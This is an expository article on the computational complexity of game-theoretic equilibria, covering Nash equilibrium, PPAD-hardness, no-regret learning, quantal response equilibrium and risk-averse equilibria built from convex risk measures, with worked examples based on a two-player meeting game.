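# When equilibria of boundedly rational, risk-averse players can be computed, and when they are unique

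## Games, equilibria and why computing them is hard

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. His proof gives no quick way to find one, and computer scientists have since collected strong evidence that no quick general method exists. This is a problem for economists who use equilibria to predict behaviour, because players are unlikely to find an equilibrium that a computer cannot. It is also a problem for engineers who want to train interacting learning systems towards an equilibrium.

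One way to make equilibria easier to compute is to model players more like people, who choose with some noise and dislike risk. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) shows that simple learning rules find the resulting equilibrium in every finite game, provided the players' noise and their aversion to the risk in their opponents' play are together large enough. This is surprising because equilibria are hard to compute in general for ordinary players.

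### Finite games and Nash equilibrium

In a finite game, each of n players picks one of finitely many actions, and player i then receives a payoff R_i(a) that depends on the whole list of actions a. Players may randomise. A mixed strategy π_i is a probability distribution over player i's actions, and π_−i stands for the strategies of everyone else. With two players the payoffs fit into a matrix R_i, with a row for each of i's own actions and a column for each of the opponent's, and the expected payoff is π_iᵀR_iπ_−i. It is convenient to minimise costs instead of maximising payoffs, so player i's cost is

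f_i(π) = −π_iᵀR_iπ_−i.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile π* with f_i(π*_i, π*_−i) ≤ f_i(π_i, π*_−i) for every player i and every alternative π_i.

Take two people who each choose between meeting places A and B. Each gets c > 0 if they choose the same place and nothing otherwise, so both matrices have c on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If the first goes to A with probability x and the second with probability y, both have the cost

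−c[xy + (1−x)(1−y)].

The derivative in x is −c(2y−1), so the first player goes to A for certain when y is above 1/2, goes to B for certain when y is below 1/2, and is indifferent when y is exactly 1/2. The same holds for the second player with the roles swapped. So even this game has three Nash equilibria: both players go to A, both go to B, or each tosses a separate coin. Each player's expected cost is −c in the first two and −c/2 in the third, because players who toss coins miss each other half the time.

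A mixed strategy is a point in a set of probability vectors, and the player's cost is linear in it. A convex game generalizes this by letting each player pick a point in any compact convex set, with a cost that is convex in the player's own choice. In *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games*, Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) list examples beyond matrix games, including firms that choose how much to produce and drivers who split traffic over several routes.

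J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that every such game with continuous costs has an equilibrium. When the other players' choices are fixed, a player's continuous cost attains its minimum on a compact set, and convexity makes the set of minimisers convex. Every profile therefore has a non-empty convex set of best replies, which varies continuously enough with the profile for Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to apply. The theorem shows that some profile is a best reply to itself, which makes it an equilibrium. Rosen also gave a condition for uniqueness, which is considerably stronger. The existence proof does not require a player's cost to be convex in the other players' choices, so an equilibrium still exists after adding to each player's cost a continuous term that is convex in that player's own choice. The models of noise and risk aversion rely on this.

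### What PPAD-hardness means

A fixed-point theorem proves that an equilibrium exists but doesn't show how to find it. The standard way to make this difficulty precise is a problem called END-OF-LINE. It involves a directed graph with exponentially many nodes, each with at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. The input is one end of a path and two small circuits that compute any node's successor and predecessor. The path must have another end, and the task is to find it or an end of any other path. Following the arrows works but may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a method that is fast in general.

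PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to END-OF-LINE. If a problem is PPAD-hard, a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for END-OF-LINE, where "fast" means that its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, credit two teams, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen, Deng and Teng, with proving that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete (in the class and as hard as anything in it) even with two players. The problem remains hard when the only payoffs are 0 and 1, including in some games whose matrices are mostly zeros, according to results collected in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026).

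This is evidence of hardness, but it isn't proof. A proposed end of a path is easy to check, so if P equalled NP, END-OF-LINE would be easy to solve, and so would finding a Nash equilibrium. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the blog Computational Complexity published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Hardness also concerns the worst case as games grow, and some games are easy. The meeting game took three lines to solve, and linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The difficulty is in finding a fast method that works for every game.

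### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

The difficulty may come from requiring an exact equilibrium. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. For two players, a very simple algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou finds one with ε = 1/2. It starts with any row for player 1, finds a column that is player 2's best reply to that row, and then finds a second row that is player 1's best reply to that column. Player 2 plays the column, and player 1 plays each of the two rows with probability 1/2. Player 1 can gain at most 1/2 by deviating, because the second row is already a best reply to the column. Player 2 can also gain at most 1/2, because the column is a best reply to the first row.

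The guarantee stood at 0.3393 for fifteen years before it fell to 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li lowered it to about 0.30954, with an algorithm and proof that OpenAI's Codex developed. That error is still large, because a player could still raise an average payoff from 0.5 to 0.8, and economists would not call that an equilibrium.

For a small error ε, the best method is close to brute force. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta observed that if each player has N actions and draws about log N/ε² of them at random from an exact equilibrium strategy, the resulting short lists are likely to reproduce every payoff to within ε. So some approximate equilibrium uses only short lists, and one can find it by trying them all. This takes roughly N^(log N/ε²) steps, more than polynomial but much less than exponential.

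Much faster algorithms seem to be impossible. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε this kind of running time is necessary, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which says that END-OF-LINE takes essentially exponential time. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to extend the match between upper and lower bounds to errors that shrink as the game grows, down to about 1/√N. Golowich's theorem also assumes a PPAD version of the PCP theorem from complexity theory. OpenAI has since proved such a version, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

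Approximate equilibria are harder to compute with more players. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile is a 1-approximate equilibrium. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that, under the same hypothesis, for any fixed error below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium with that error. With an error of 0.99, the problem stays hard even if only a small fraction of the players have to be within that error of a best response.

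In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the better-known counterpart of the PPAD hypothesis, which concerned the logic problem 3-SAT, with a proof formalised in the checker Lean. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms save only logarithmic factors in the exponent, and that the PPAD hypothesis already allows for savings of that size. So the lower bounds stand, though it would be odd to be quite as confident in their premise as a year ago. PPAD-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis. For two players, it is still unknown how far below 0.30954 a polynomial-time algorithm can get before it reaches Rubinstein's barrier, which is some small constant.

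### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Instead of handing the payoff table to a computer, one can let the players learn. Suppose they play the same game for T rounds, with strategies π^t in round t. Player i's regret is

Reg_i(T) = Σ_t f_i(π^t) − min over π_i of Σ_t f_i(π_i, π^t_−i),

the gap between the total cost i paid and the total cost of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A method has no regret if Reg_i(T)/T tends to zero (or below) whatever the opponents do. Such methods exist and are simple. The most studied family, "follow the regularised leader", has the player choose in each round the strategy that minimises total past cost plus a convex penalty, and its regret grows no faster than √T.

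Players who learn naively may never coordinate. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) describes a version of the meeting game with slightly unequal payoffs, in which each player best-replies to how often the other has chosen each place so far. If they start at different places, they switch at the same moments and never meet, though either would have done better by staying in one place.

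When every player has vanishing regret, the history of play does approach a kind of equilibrium. Let μ be the empirical distribution of play: pick a round t at random, then draw everyone's actions from π^t. For any fixed alternative π_i,

E_μ[cost to i] − E_μ[cost to i if i always used π_i] = (1/T) Σ_t [f_i(π^t) − f_i(π_i, π^t_−i)] ≤ Reg_i(T)/T.

The right-hand side goes to zero. In the limit, then, no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the others went on drawing from μ. A joint distribution with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium, or CCE. The argument makes no assumption about the payoffs, so in a one-shot game CCE are easy to find whatever the game. (In games that run over many stages this ease partly disappears, since stationary CCE are PPAD-hard.)

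However, CCE is a weak solution concept, partly because a game can have many CCE. In the meeting game, let p_AA, p_AB, p_BA and p_BB be the probabilities of the four outcomes. A distribution is a CCE exactly when p_AA and p_BB are each at least as large as both p_AB and p_BA. These distributions form a solid three-dimensional region, whereas the game has only three Nash equilibria.

Most of these distributions also require coordination. For example, putting probability 1/2 on both players going to A and 1/2 on both going to B gives a CCE, because each player's expected cost is −c and committing to either place would raise it to −c/2. To play it, the two need a common signal, such as a coin they can both see. If each randomises independently using their own marginal distribution, this is the same as tossing separate coins, and each player's expected cost is −c/2.

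A CCE can even consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which no sensible player would choose. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's example amounts to adding two inferior copies, A⁻ and B⁻, to the meeting game. A⁻ leads to the same place as A but has a cost δ higher whatever the other player does, and likewise for B⁻, so both copies are strictly dominated. Suppose a shared coin sends the players to (A⁻, A⁻) or (B⁻, B⁻), giving each a cost of −c + δ. A player who instead commits to A in advance avoids the extra δ but meets the other player only half the time, for an expected cost of −c/2. The distribution is therefore a CCE for any δ up to c/2. The players' marginal distributions, played independently, do not form a Nash equilibrium, because each player would switch to A or B.

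The no-regret guarantee has this defect, but not every no-regret algorithm does. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also prove that a large class of no-regret methods stops playing strictly dominated actions in the long run. The problem also disappears in two-player zero-sum games, where the players reach a Nash equilibrium if each independently plays their marginal distribution from any CCE.

### Why learning cannot reach Nash equilibrium in every game

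In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no learning rule in a broad class converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. The class consists of deterministic, continuous-time rules that react to current play and are uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's play and on that player's own payoffs but not on the payoffs of others. The players lack information about each other's payoffs, which unlimited computation would not supply. No-regret methods are uncoupled by construction, so the theorem applies to them, as Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues observe in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (2020). The theorem does not cover rules that search at random, which can reach equilibrium, but slowly.

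Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove went further in 2023 by dropping the restriction on information. They used a topological argument to show that for some games, no continuous rule for moving players from one strategy profile to the next can both stay put at every Nash equilibrium and lead to equilibrium from everywhere else, even if the rule is tailored to the game. The games in their proof are degenerate, so their special payoff structure would not survive a small perturbation. For approximate equilibria, however, they proved that a similar failure occurs on a set of games of positive measure, so it is not confined to exceptional games.

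Flokas and colleagues show that under the family of methods called follow the regularised leader, run in continuous time, an equilibrium is stable and attracts nearby play exactly when it is strict, meaning that every player has a single best reply. In the meeting game, both going to A and both going to B are strict equilibria. The equilibrium in which both toss coins is not, so a small push away from 1/2 sends the players to one place or the other. A game with only mixed equilibria has no stable resting point under these methods.

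These theorems all concern Nash equilibria of the game with its original costs, so they do not rule out methods that converge to the equilibrium of a modified game.

### Three meanings of "tractable"

Mazumdar and colleagues call their equilibria tractable, and the word covers three different things in their paper.

- **Polynomial time.** Given the full payoff table, an algorithm finds the equilibrium, to within a chosen error, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the table and in one over the error. PPAD-hardness is evidence that Nash equilibrium fails this test.
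- **Decentralised learning.** Players who each run their own no-regret method, without seeing one another's payoffs, approach the equilibrium through play. When they do so in polynomially many cheap rounds, polynomial time follows. The converse is less clear. Mazumdar and colleagues mention smoothed Nash equilibrium, an approximate notion that an algorithm can find efficiently, but for which they knew of no decentralised method.
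- **A guarantee without knowledge of the payoffs.** One can tell in advance, from facts about the players alone, that the equilibrium will be computable or learnable in whatever game they meet.

CCE pass all three tests but are too weak to be of much use. Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games can be computed in polynomial time, and the time-average of no-regret play approaches it, but checking that a game is zero-sum requires knowing the payoffs. With enough noise in the players' choices, equilibria of other games can also be computed in polynomial time and learned, but the amount of noise needed still depends on the payoffs.

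## Quantal response equilibrium: noisy choice on its own

In the meeting game, a player's best reply jumps from always B to always A as the partner's probability of going to A passes 1/2. Real people are not that sensitive to small differences. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the jump with a smooth response. Their players choose better actions more often than worse ones and expect the others to do the same.

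### Quantal responses

Suppose a player expects a payoff u_j from action j, given how the others play. The player adds a random shock e_j to each of these payoffs and picks the action with the highest total. Action j then has probability

σ_j(u) = Pr(u_j + e_j ≥ u_k + e_k for every action k).

The function σ is the player's quantal response function ("quantal" because the choice is among separate options). A quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, is a profile in which every player's strategy is the quantal response to the payoffs that the others' strategies produce, so that π_i = σ_i(R_iπ_−i) for every i. If the shocks have a continuous distribution, the right-hand side varies continuously with π, so at least one QRE exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

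Most applications use the logit version, in which the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution. The response is then

σ_j(u) = exp(u_j/ε) / Σ_k exp(u_k/ε),

where ε > 0 is the noise level. When ε is very large the player chooses almost uniformly, and when it is near zero the player almost always picks the best action. (Experimental papers usually write λ for 1/ε.)

The same response comes out of an ordinary minimisation with no shocks in it. Add to the player's cost ε times the negative entropy Σ_j π_j log π_j, a strictly convex function that is smallest when the strategy is uniform. The player now minimises

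−Σ_j π_j u_j + ε Σ_j π_j log π_j.

Write q for the logit response and Z for the sum in its denominator. Then u_j = ε log q_j + ε log Z, and substituting this turns the cost into

ε Σ_j π_j log(π_j/q_j) − ε log Z.

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and q, which is zero when π = q and positive otherwise. So the logit response is the unique minimiser, and a logit QRE is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which player i has cost −π_iᵀR_iπ_−i + ε_iν_i(π_i), where the regulariser ν_i is negative entropy.

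Other regularisers produce different noise. The log-barrier, ν(π) = −Σ_j log π_j, leads to the response π_j = ε/(μ − u_j), where μ is the one number above every u_j that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As ε shrinks, mistakes become rare much more slowly than under the logit response. If one of two actions is better by 1 and ε = 0.1, a logit player picks the worse action about once in 22,000 plays, and a log-barrier player picks it 9% of the time. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed in 2002 that with four or more actions no distribution of payoff shocks produces the log-barrier response, so regularisers allow more kinds of response than the original payoff-shock model. *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (2025), the conference version of Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi's paper, therefore defines a quantal response as any continuous rule that gives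 better actions higher probability.

### What kind of irrationality this is

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, list several readings of the shocks. A shock may be an error in working out an expected payoff, perhaps because thinking takes effort, a real part of the player's payoff that the modeller left out, or just a device for smoothing best replies. With logit or log-barrier noise, mistakes become rarer as the loss in expected payoff grows.

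Quantal response equilibrium assumes a mild form of irrationality. The players hold correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action, mistakes included, which is a strong assumption about people who can't reliably pick the better of two options. They also respond only to expected payoffs and not to risk, so they are as likely to choose a certain 5 as an even chance of 0 or 10.

Logit choice probabilities also don't depend on how similar the actions are. Suppose a player in the meeting game can reach A by either of two roads and thinks the partner is equally likely to be at A or B. All three actions have the same expected payoff, so each gets probability 1/3. The player therefore goes to A with probability 2/3, up from 1/2 with a single road, although the destinations are the same. Gérard Debreu raised this objection to the logit rule in 1960.

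### The meeting game with noise

Let the two players go to A with probabilities x and y. For the first player, A is better than B by c(2y − 1), so the logit response is

x = L(y), where L(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−c(2y − 1)/ε)).

The second player's condition is y = L(x). If x were larger than y, then x = L(y) would be smaller than L(x) = y, because L is increasing. So x and y must be equal, and it is enough to solve x = L(x).

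One solution is always x = 1/2, where the slope of L is c/(2ε). Substituting m = 2x − 1 turns the condition into m = tanh(cm/(2ε)). For positive m, the right-hand side is a concave curve that starts at the origin with slope c/(2ε), so it meets the left-hand side exactly once if that slope exceeds 1 and never otherwise. By symmetry, the same holds for negative m. The game therefore has exactly one logit QRE if c ≤ 2ε and exactly three if c > 2ε.

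With noise ε = 1 and stakes c = 1, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. If they start at x = 0.6 and keep responding to each other, they move to 0.55, then 0.525, and so on towards 1/2. If the stakes rise to c = 4 and the noise stays the same, there are three equilibria, at x ≈ 0.979, 0.5 and 0.021. Starting from 0.6, the players now move to 0.69, 0.82 and 0.93, and settle at 0.979.

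The log-barrier gives the same pattern with a different threshold. Its equilibrium condition reduces to x = 1/2 or x(1 − x) = ε/c, and the second equation has two more solutions exactly when c > 4ε.

Multiplying all payoffs and ε by the same number multiplies each player's objective by that number, so the equilibria depend only on the ratio of noise to payoffs. Raising the stakes at fixed noise therefore has the same effect as reducing the noise at fixed stakes. No fixed ε gives uniqueness in every game, because the meeting game with c = 3ε has three logit equilibria however large ε is. Mazumdar and colleagues note that in larger games the noise that existing methods need can also depend on the number of actions, and that they know of no class of QRE that is computable in all games.

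### Low noise and approximate Nash equilibrium

Having three equilibria doesn't make a game hard, and the meeting game is easy at any noise level. The case for hardness goes through approximate Nash equilibrium. Let π be a logit QRE in which player i has A actions and expected payoffs u, and write H for entropy, which lies between 0 and log A. Since π_i minimises the noisy cost, any other strategy π′_i satisfies

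u·π′_i − u·π_i ≤ ε[H(π_i) − H(π′_i)] ≤ ε log A.

The left-hand side is what the player would gain by deviating in the original game, so a logit QRE with noise ε is an approximate Nash equilibrium with error at most ε log A. In the numerical example above, the bound is 0.69 and the actual error at x ≈ 0.979 is 0.08. For the log-barrier, multiplying the response formula by μ − u_j and summing over actions shows that the error is below εA, a weaker bound.

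Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, use this bound to look for Nash equilibria. They run stochastic gradient descent to search for a point where each player's noisy gradient vanishes. Every action in a logit QRE has positive probability (at least 1/(1 + (A − 1)e^(1/ε)) when payoffs lie between 0 and 1), so the search can ignore the boundary of the strategy set. The method beats earlier solvers in some games and gets stuck near saddle points in others. Tatarenko and Etesami (2025), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex*, build on the same bound. They call their algorithms heuristics because they expect no efficient method in general.

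### Which hardness follows

A fast method for computing low-noise QRE would also compute approximate Nash equilibria quickly. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that no algorithm can approximate a two-player equilibrium in time polynomial in both the game's size and 1/error, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) gives the form useful here, which is that for any constant k > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find an equilibrium with error N^(−k) when two players have N actions each.

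If ε = N^(−k)/(2 log N), a logit QRE of the game has Nash error at most half of N^(−k). The other half allows for numerical error, which matters because logit probabilities are usually irrational. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) remarks that QRE has no very natural notion of approximation, but here it is enough to require that no player can reduce their noisy cost by more than δ. The Nash error is then at most δ + ε log N. Computing a logit QRE, even approximately, is therefore PPAD-hard when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the noise shrinks like a power of 1/N.

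The problem is just as hard if ε stays at 1, or any other constant, and the payoffs grow like N^k log N instead, because these are the same games in different units. So no noise level makes logit QRE computable in polynomial time in every game, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. When the noise shrinks only like 1/log N, the Nash error is a constant, and Rubinstein's conditional lower bound of roughly N^(log N) steps applies instead.

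The argument fails when payoffs stay between 0 and 1, ε is constant and N grows, because the bound ε log N eventually exceeds 1 and becomes trivial. With two players and ε above 1/2, repeated logit responses converge quickly to the only equilibrium. For smaller constants, one can adapt the short-list search of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta by trying every pair of short lists of actions and computing each player's logit response to the other's list. Some pair nearly reproduces the equilibrium payoffs, and the responses to it are close to an equilibrium because logit responses vary smoothly with payoffs. This search takes about N^(log N) steps for a fixed accuracy, so PPAD-hardness in this range would be very surprising, though a polynomial-time method would still need a new idea.

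*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) proves that two-player zero-sum games have a unique logit QRE at every positive noise level ε. It also gives an algorithm whose error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The number of steps guaranteed to suffice grows polynomially, like 1/ε², as ε falls.

Approximate logit QRE probably lie in PPAD, which would give a matching upper bound and make them no harder to compute than Nash equilibria. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) shows that approximate equilibria of its own class of games are in PPAD by treating the games as concave (convex games written with payoffs) and applying a 2023 result by Papadimitriou and co-authors. The entropy-regularised game is also concave. Entropy has an infinite slope at the boundary, but the lower bound on probabilities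 lets us cut the boundary off, so the same result should apply.

The closest direct theorem is in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020), which proves that finding an equilibrium between one fully rational player and one logit player is PPAD-hard. The proof also works by reducing the noise until the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The paper describes QRE between two noisy players as computationally tractable, citing McKelvey and Palfrey and a 2005 paper by Theodore Turocy. Numerical methods do often work in practice, but the same reduction works when both players are noisy, so QRE can't be tractable for all games and noise levels if PPAD is hard.

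### Following equilibrium as the noise falls

Most of those numerical methods start with so much noise that everyone plays uniformly, then track the equilibrium as ε falls. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the limits of logit QRE are Nash equilibria, and that in almost every game the path from uniform play leads to a single Nash equilibrium. The exactly symmetric meeting game is an exception, because its path forks at ε = c/2. If meeting at A is worth slightly more than meeting at B, the path doesn't fork and leads both players to A.

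*A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a smooth path also exists for a variant of logit QRE in games with several moves. However, the existence of a path does not limit its length. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) studies similar methods, which gradually deform an easy game into the one of interest. It shows that finding the equilibrium at the end of such a path is PSPACE-complete, which means as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. This is thought to be much harder than PPAD, where the end of any path will do. The path can also reverse direction exponentially many times, which for logit would mean repeatedly raising the noise before lowering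 it further.

The theorem covers the tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten and several related algorithms, but not the logit path. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that such hardness holds generally for methods of this type. The logit path is probably no exception, but that is a guess. Computing a low-noise QRE is PPAD-hard even if the guess is wrong, because that result applies to every method, including those that follow no path.

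### Whether QRE can fit anything

QRE became popular because it fits experimental data much better than Nash equilibrium does, but Haile and colleagues showed that a good fit may mean very little. In any finite game, any behaviour that gives every action positive probability is a QRE for some distribution of shocks. This remains true if a player's shocks must all have the same distribution, or if they must be independent across actions, and fails only if both are required.

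The meeting game with c = 1 illustrates their construction. Suppose the first player goes to A 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time, so that they miss each other in 82% of rounds. A is better for the first player by 0.8 on average, yet this player picks B 90% of the time. The following shocks produce these choices. Let the shock to A be uniform between −5 and 5, and let the shock to B be 1 higher, wrapping round to the bottom of the range when it would pass 5. Both shocks are then uniform with mean zero. In 90% of cases B's shock is higher by 1, which outweighs A's advantage of 0.8, and the player picks B. In the other 10% A's shock is higher by 9, and the player picks A. Swapping A and B gives shocks that produce the second player's choices, so this absurd pattern is a QRE.

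Logit QRE rules the pattern out, since a logit player never chooses the worse action more than half the time. But logit QRE can be hard to refute with a single game. If both players go to A with the same frequency x, the noise level ε = c(2x − 1)/log(x/(1 − x)) fits their behavior perfectly, whatever x is. The predictions are sharper when players have more actions or when the same ε must fit different games.

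Haile and colleagues conclude that any test of QRE needs further assumptions, not that QRE should be abandoned. The replies add different ones. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accept that the shocks need restricting and put axioms directly on the response function. It must be continuous, give every action positive probability, make an action more likely when its own payoff rises, and make better actions more likely than worse ones. The last requirement alone excludes the 82% example. A later chapter, *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, uses an asymmetric matching pennies game to show that these axioms strongly restrict which data QRE allows, even without a formula for the noise. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, avoids choosing a formula by predicting a set of outcomes instead of a point.

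Another reply is to compare choices across games. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum 2018) allows any distribution of shocks but requires it to stay the same when payoffs change. The choice probabilities σ(u) are then the gradient of a convex function of expected payoffs, φ(u) = E[max_j(u_j + e_j)], where e_j is the shock to action j. Convexity gives φ(u′) ≥ φ(u) + σ(u)·(u′ − u) for any two games. Adding these inequalities around a cycle of games cancels every φ and leaves inequalities that involve only observed choices and payoffs. With two actions, they require people to choose an action at least as often when its expected payoff advantage is larger. In a matching pennies experiment, the pooled data violated these inequalities, but for more than half of the individual subjects the test could not reject them.

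The assumption that the shocks don't change is also the weak point of this reply. Haile and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the noise needed to fit the data varies with the scale of the payoffs. If so, ε depends partly on the game, and a value measured in one game can't be used in another with higher stakes. A guarantee of tractability that holds for all payoffs at a given ε is also less useful if ε changes with the payoffs.

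Noise alone may not be enough to describe behaviour. In a 2003 study of asymmetric matching pennies, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed shocks. They could fit the data once they let the players be risk-averse.

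## Risk aversion towards opponents' play

Players in a quantal response equilibrium respond only to expected payoffs. But a cautious player may prefer a guaranteed payoff of 5 to one that will be either 0 or 10, depending on an opponent's choice. Mazumdar and colleagues model this caution with convex risk measures, a tool from mathematical finance.

### Convex risk measures

A convex risk measure ρ assigns a cost ρ(X) to an uncertain payoff X and satisfies three axioms:

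- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: a certain bonus m lowers the cost by m, so ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m.
- Convexity: ρ(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1−λ)ρ(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1.

Translation invariance puts ρ(X) in the same units as the payoff X. If ρ(0) = 0, then −ρ(X) is the certain amount the player finds as good as X. Convexity means that splitting a stake between two bets is never worse than the average of the two bets taken alone.

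The expected loss E[−X] and conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst α share of cases, both satisfy all three axioms. Expectation minus variance, a traditional rule in portfolio theory, violates monotonicity. Under this rule, a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 is worth 1 − 9 = −8, so a player who followed it would pay to avoid receiving the ticket.

### The imagined adversary

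Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied proved in 2002 that, with finitely many outcomes, ρ is a convex risk measure exactly when some penalty function D gives

ρ(X) = sup_p (E_p[−X] − D(p)),

where p ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes. It is easy to check that this formula satisfies the axioms. For a fixed p the bracket is an affine function of X, and a supremum of affine functions is convex. Monotonicity holds because probabilities are never negative, and translation invariance holds because they sum to 1. In the other direction, a convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes. Monotonicity and translation invariance force the slopes of each plane to be minus a probability distribution p, and the height of the plane determines D(p).

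In a game, the uncertainty comes from the opponents' strategies π_−i. The penalty therefore measures how far p is from π_−i, and player i's cost becomes

f_i(π) = sup_p [−π_iᵀR_i p − (1/τ_i)D_i(p, π_−i)].

Player i evaluates a strategy as if an imagined adversary chose the opponents' play. The adversary tries to raise player i's cost but is penalized for departing from the opponents' actual play. With several opponents, a single adversary picks a distribution over their joint actions. A larger τ_i reduces the penalty and makes the player more risk-averse. Here the adversary is only a way of calculating a cost, but the method for learning these equilibria treats it as an actual player.

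### The entropic risk measure

If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ρ is the entropic risk measure and the supremum has a closed form. Let u_j = [R_1ᵀπ_1]_j be player 1's expected payoff when the opponent plays j, let Z = Σ_j π_2(j) exp(−τu_j), and let q_j = π_2(j) exp(−τu_j)/Z. The same substitution that produced the logit response turns the bracket into

(1/τ)[log Z − KL(p, q)],

which is largest at p = q. The cost is therefore

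f_1(π) = (1/τ) log Σ_j π_2(j) exp(−τ[R_1ᵀπ_1]_j).

The adversary multiplies the real probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially as player 1's payoff falls. If player 1 has an even chance of getting 0 or 10, τ = 0.01 raises the imagined probability of 0 only to 0.52, and the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed payoff of 4.88. With τ = 0.1, the probability is 0.73 and the gamble is worth 3.80. With τ = 1, the player treats the bad outcome as almost certain, and the value falls to 0.69.

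For small τ, the cost is approximately −E[u] + (τ/2)Var(u), so it tends to the ordinary expected cost as τ goes to 0. As τ goes to infinity, the term with the lowest payoff dominates the sum, and the cost tends to −min_j u_j. A player who minimises this limiting cost chooses the maximin strategy, which has the highest guaranteed expected payoff, whatever the opponent plays.

The minimum in the second limit covers only actions that the opponent plays with positive probability. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a car approaching a family who want to cross the road. It is a Nash equilibrium for the car to keep its speed and the family to wait, but if the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 and −100. Entropic risk aversion doesn't make the car slow down, however large τ is, because the family crosses with probability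 0 and the adversary can only rescale probabilities, which leaves 0 unchanged. Lanzetti and colleagues therefore measure distance by optimal transport, which lets the adversary shift probability to unused actions. With a suitable amount of robustness, it becomes an equilibrium for the car to slow down and the family to wait.

Noise also removes the problem. With an entropy regulariser and bounded payoffs, every action's probability stays above a positive bound that doesn't depend on τ, so the maximin limit holds.

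### Aggregate and action-dependent risk aversion

The cost f_i averages over the player's own actions before it applies the risk measure. Mazumdar and colleagues call this aggregate risk aversion. Under their alternative, action-dependent risk aversion, the player works out the risk of each action separately and then takes the average,

f_i^act(π) = Σ_a π_i(a) ρ(R_i(a, ·)),

where R_i(a, ·) is the uncertain payoff of action a.

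In the meeting game with c = 1, τ = 2 and a partner who tosses a fair coin, going to A gives a payoff of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its entropic cost is (1/2) log((1 + e⁻²)/2) ≈ −0.28. Going to B has the same cost. If the player also tosses a fair coin, the action-dependent cost is still −0.28, but the aggregate cost is −0.5, because the player's average payoff is 1/2 wherever the partner goes.

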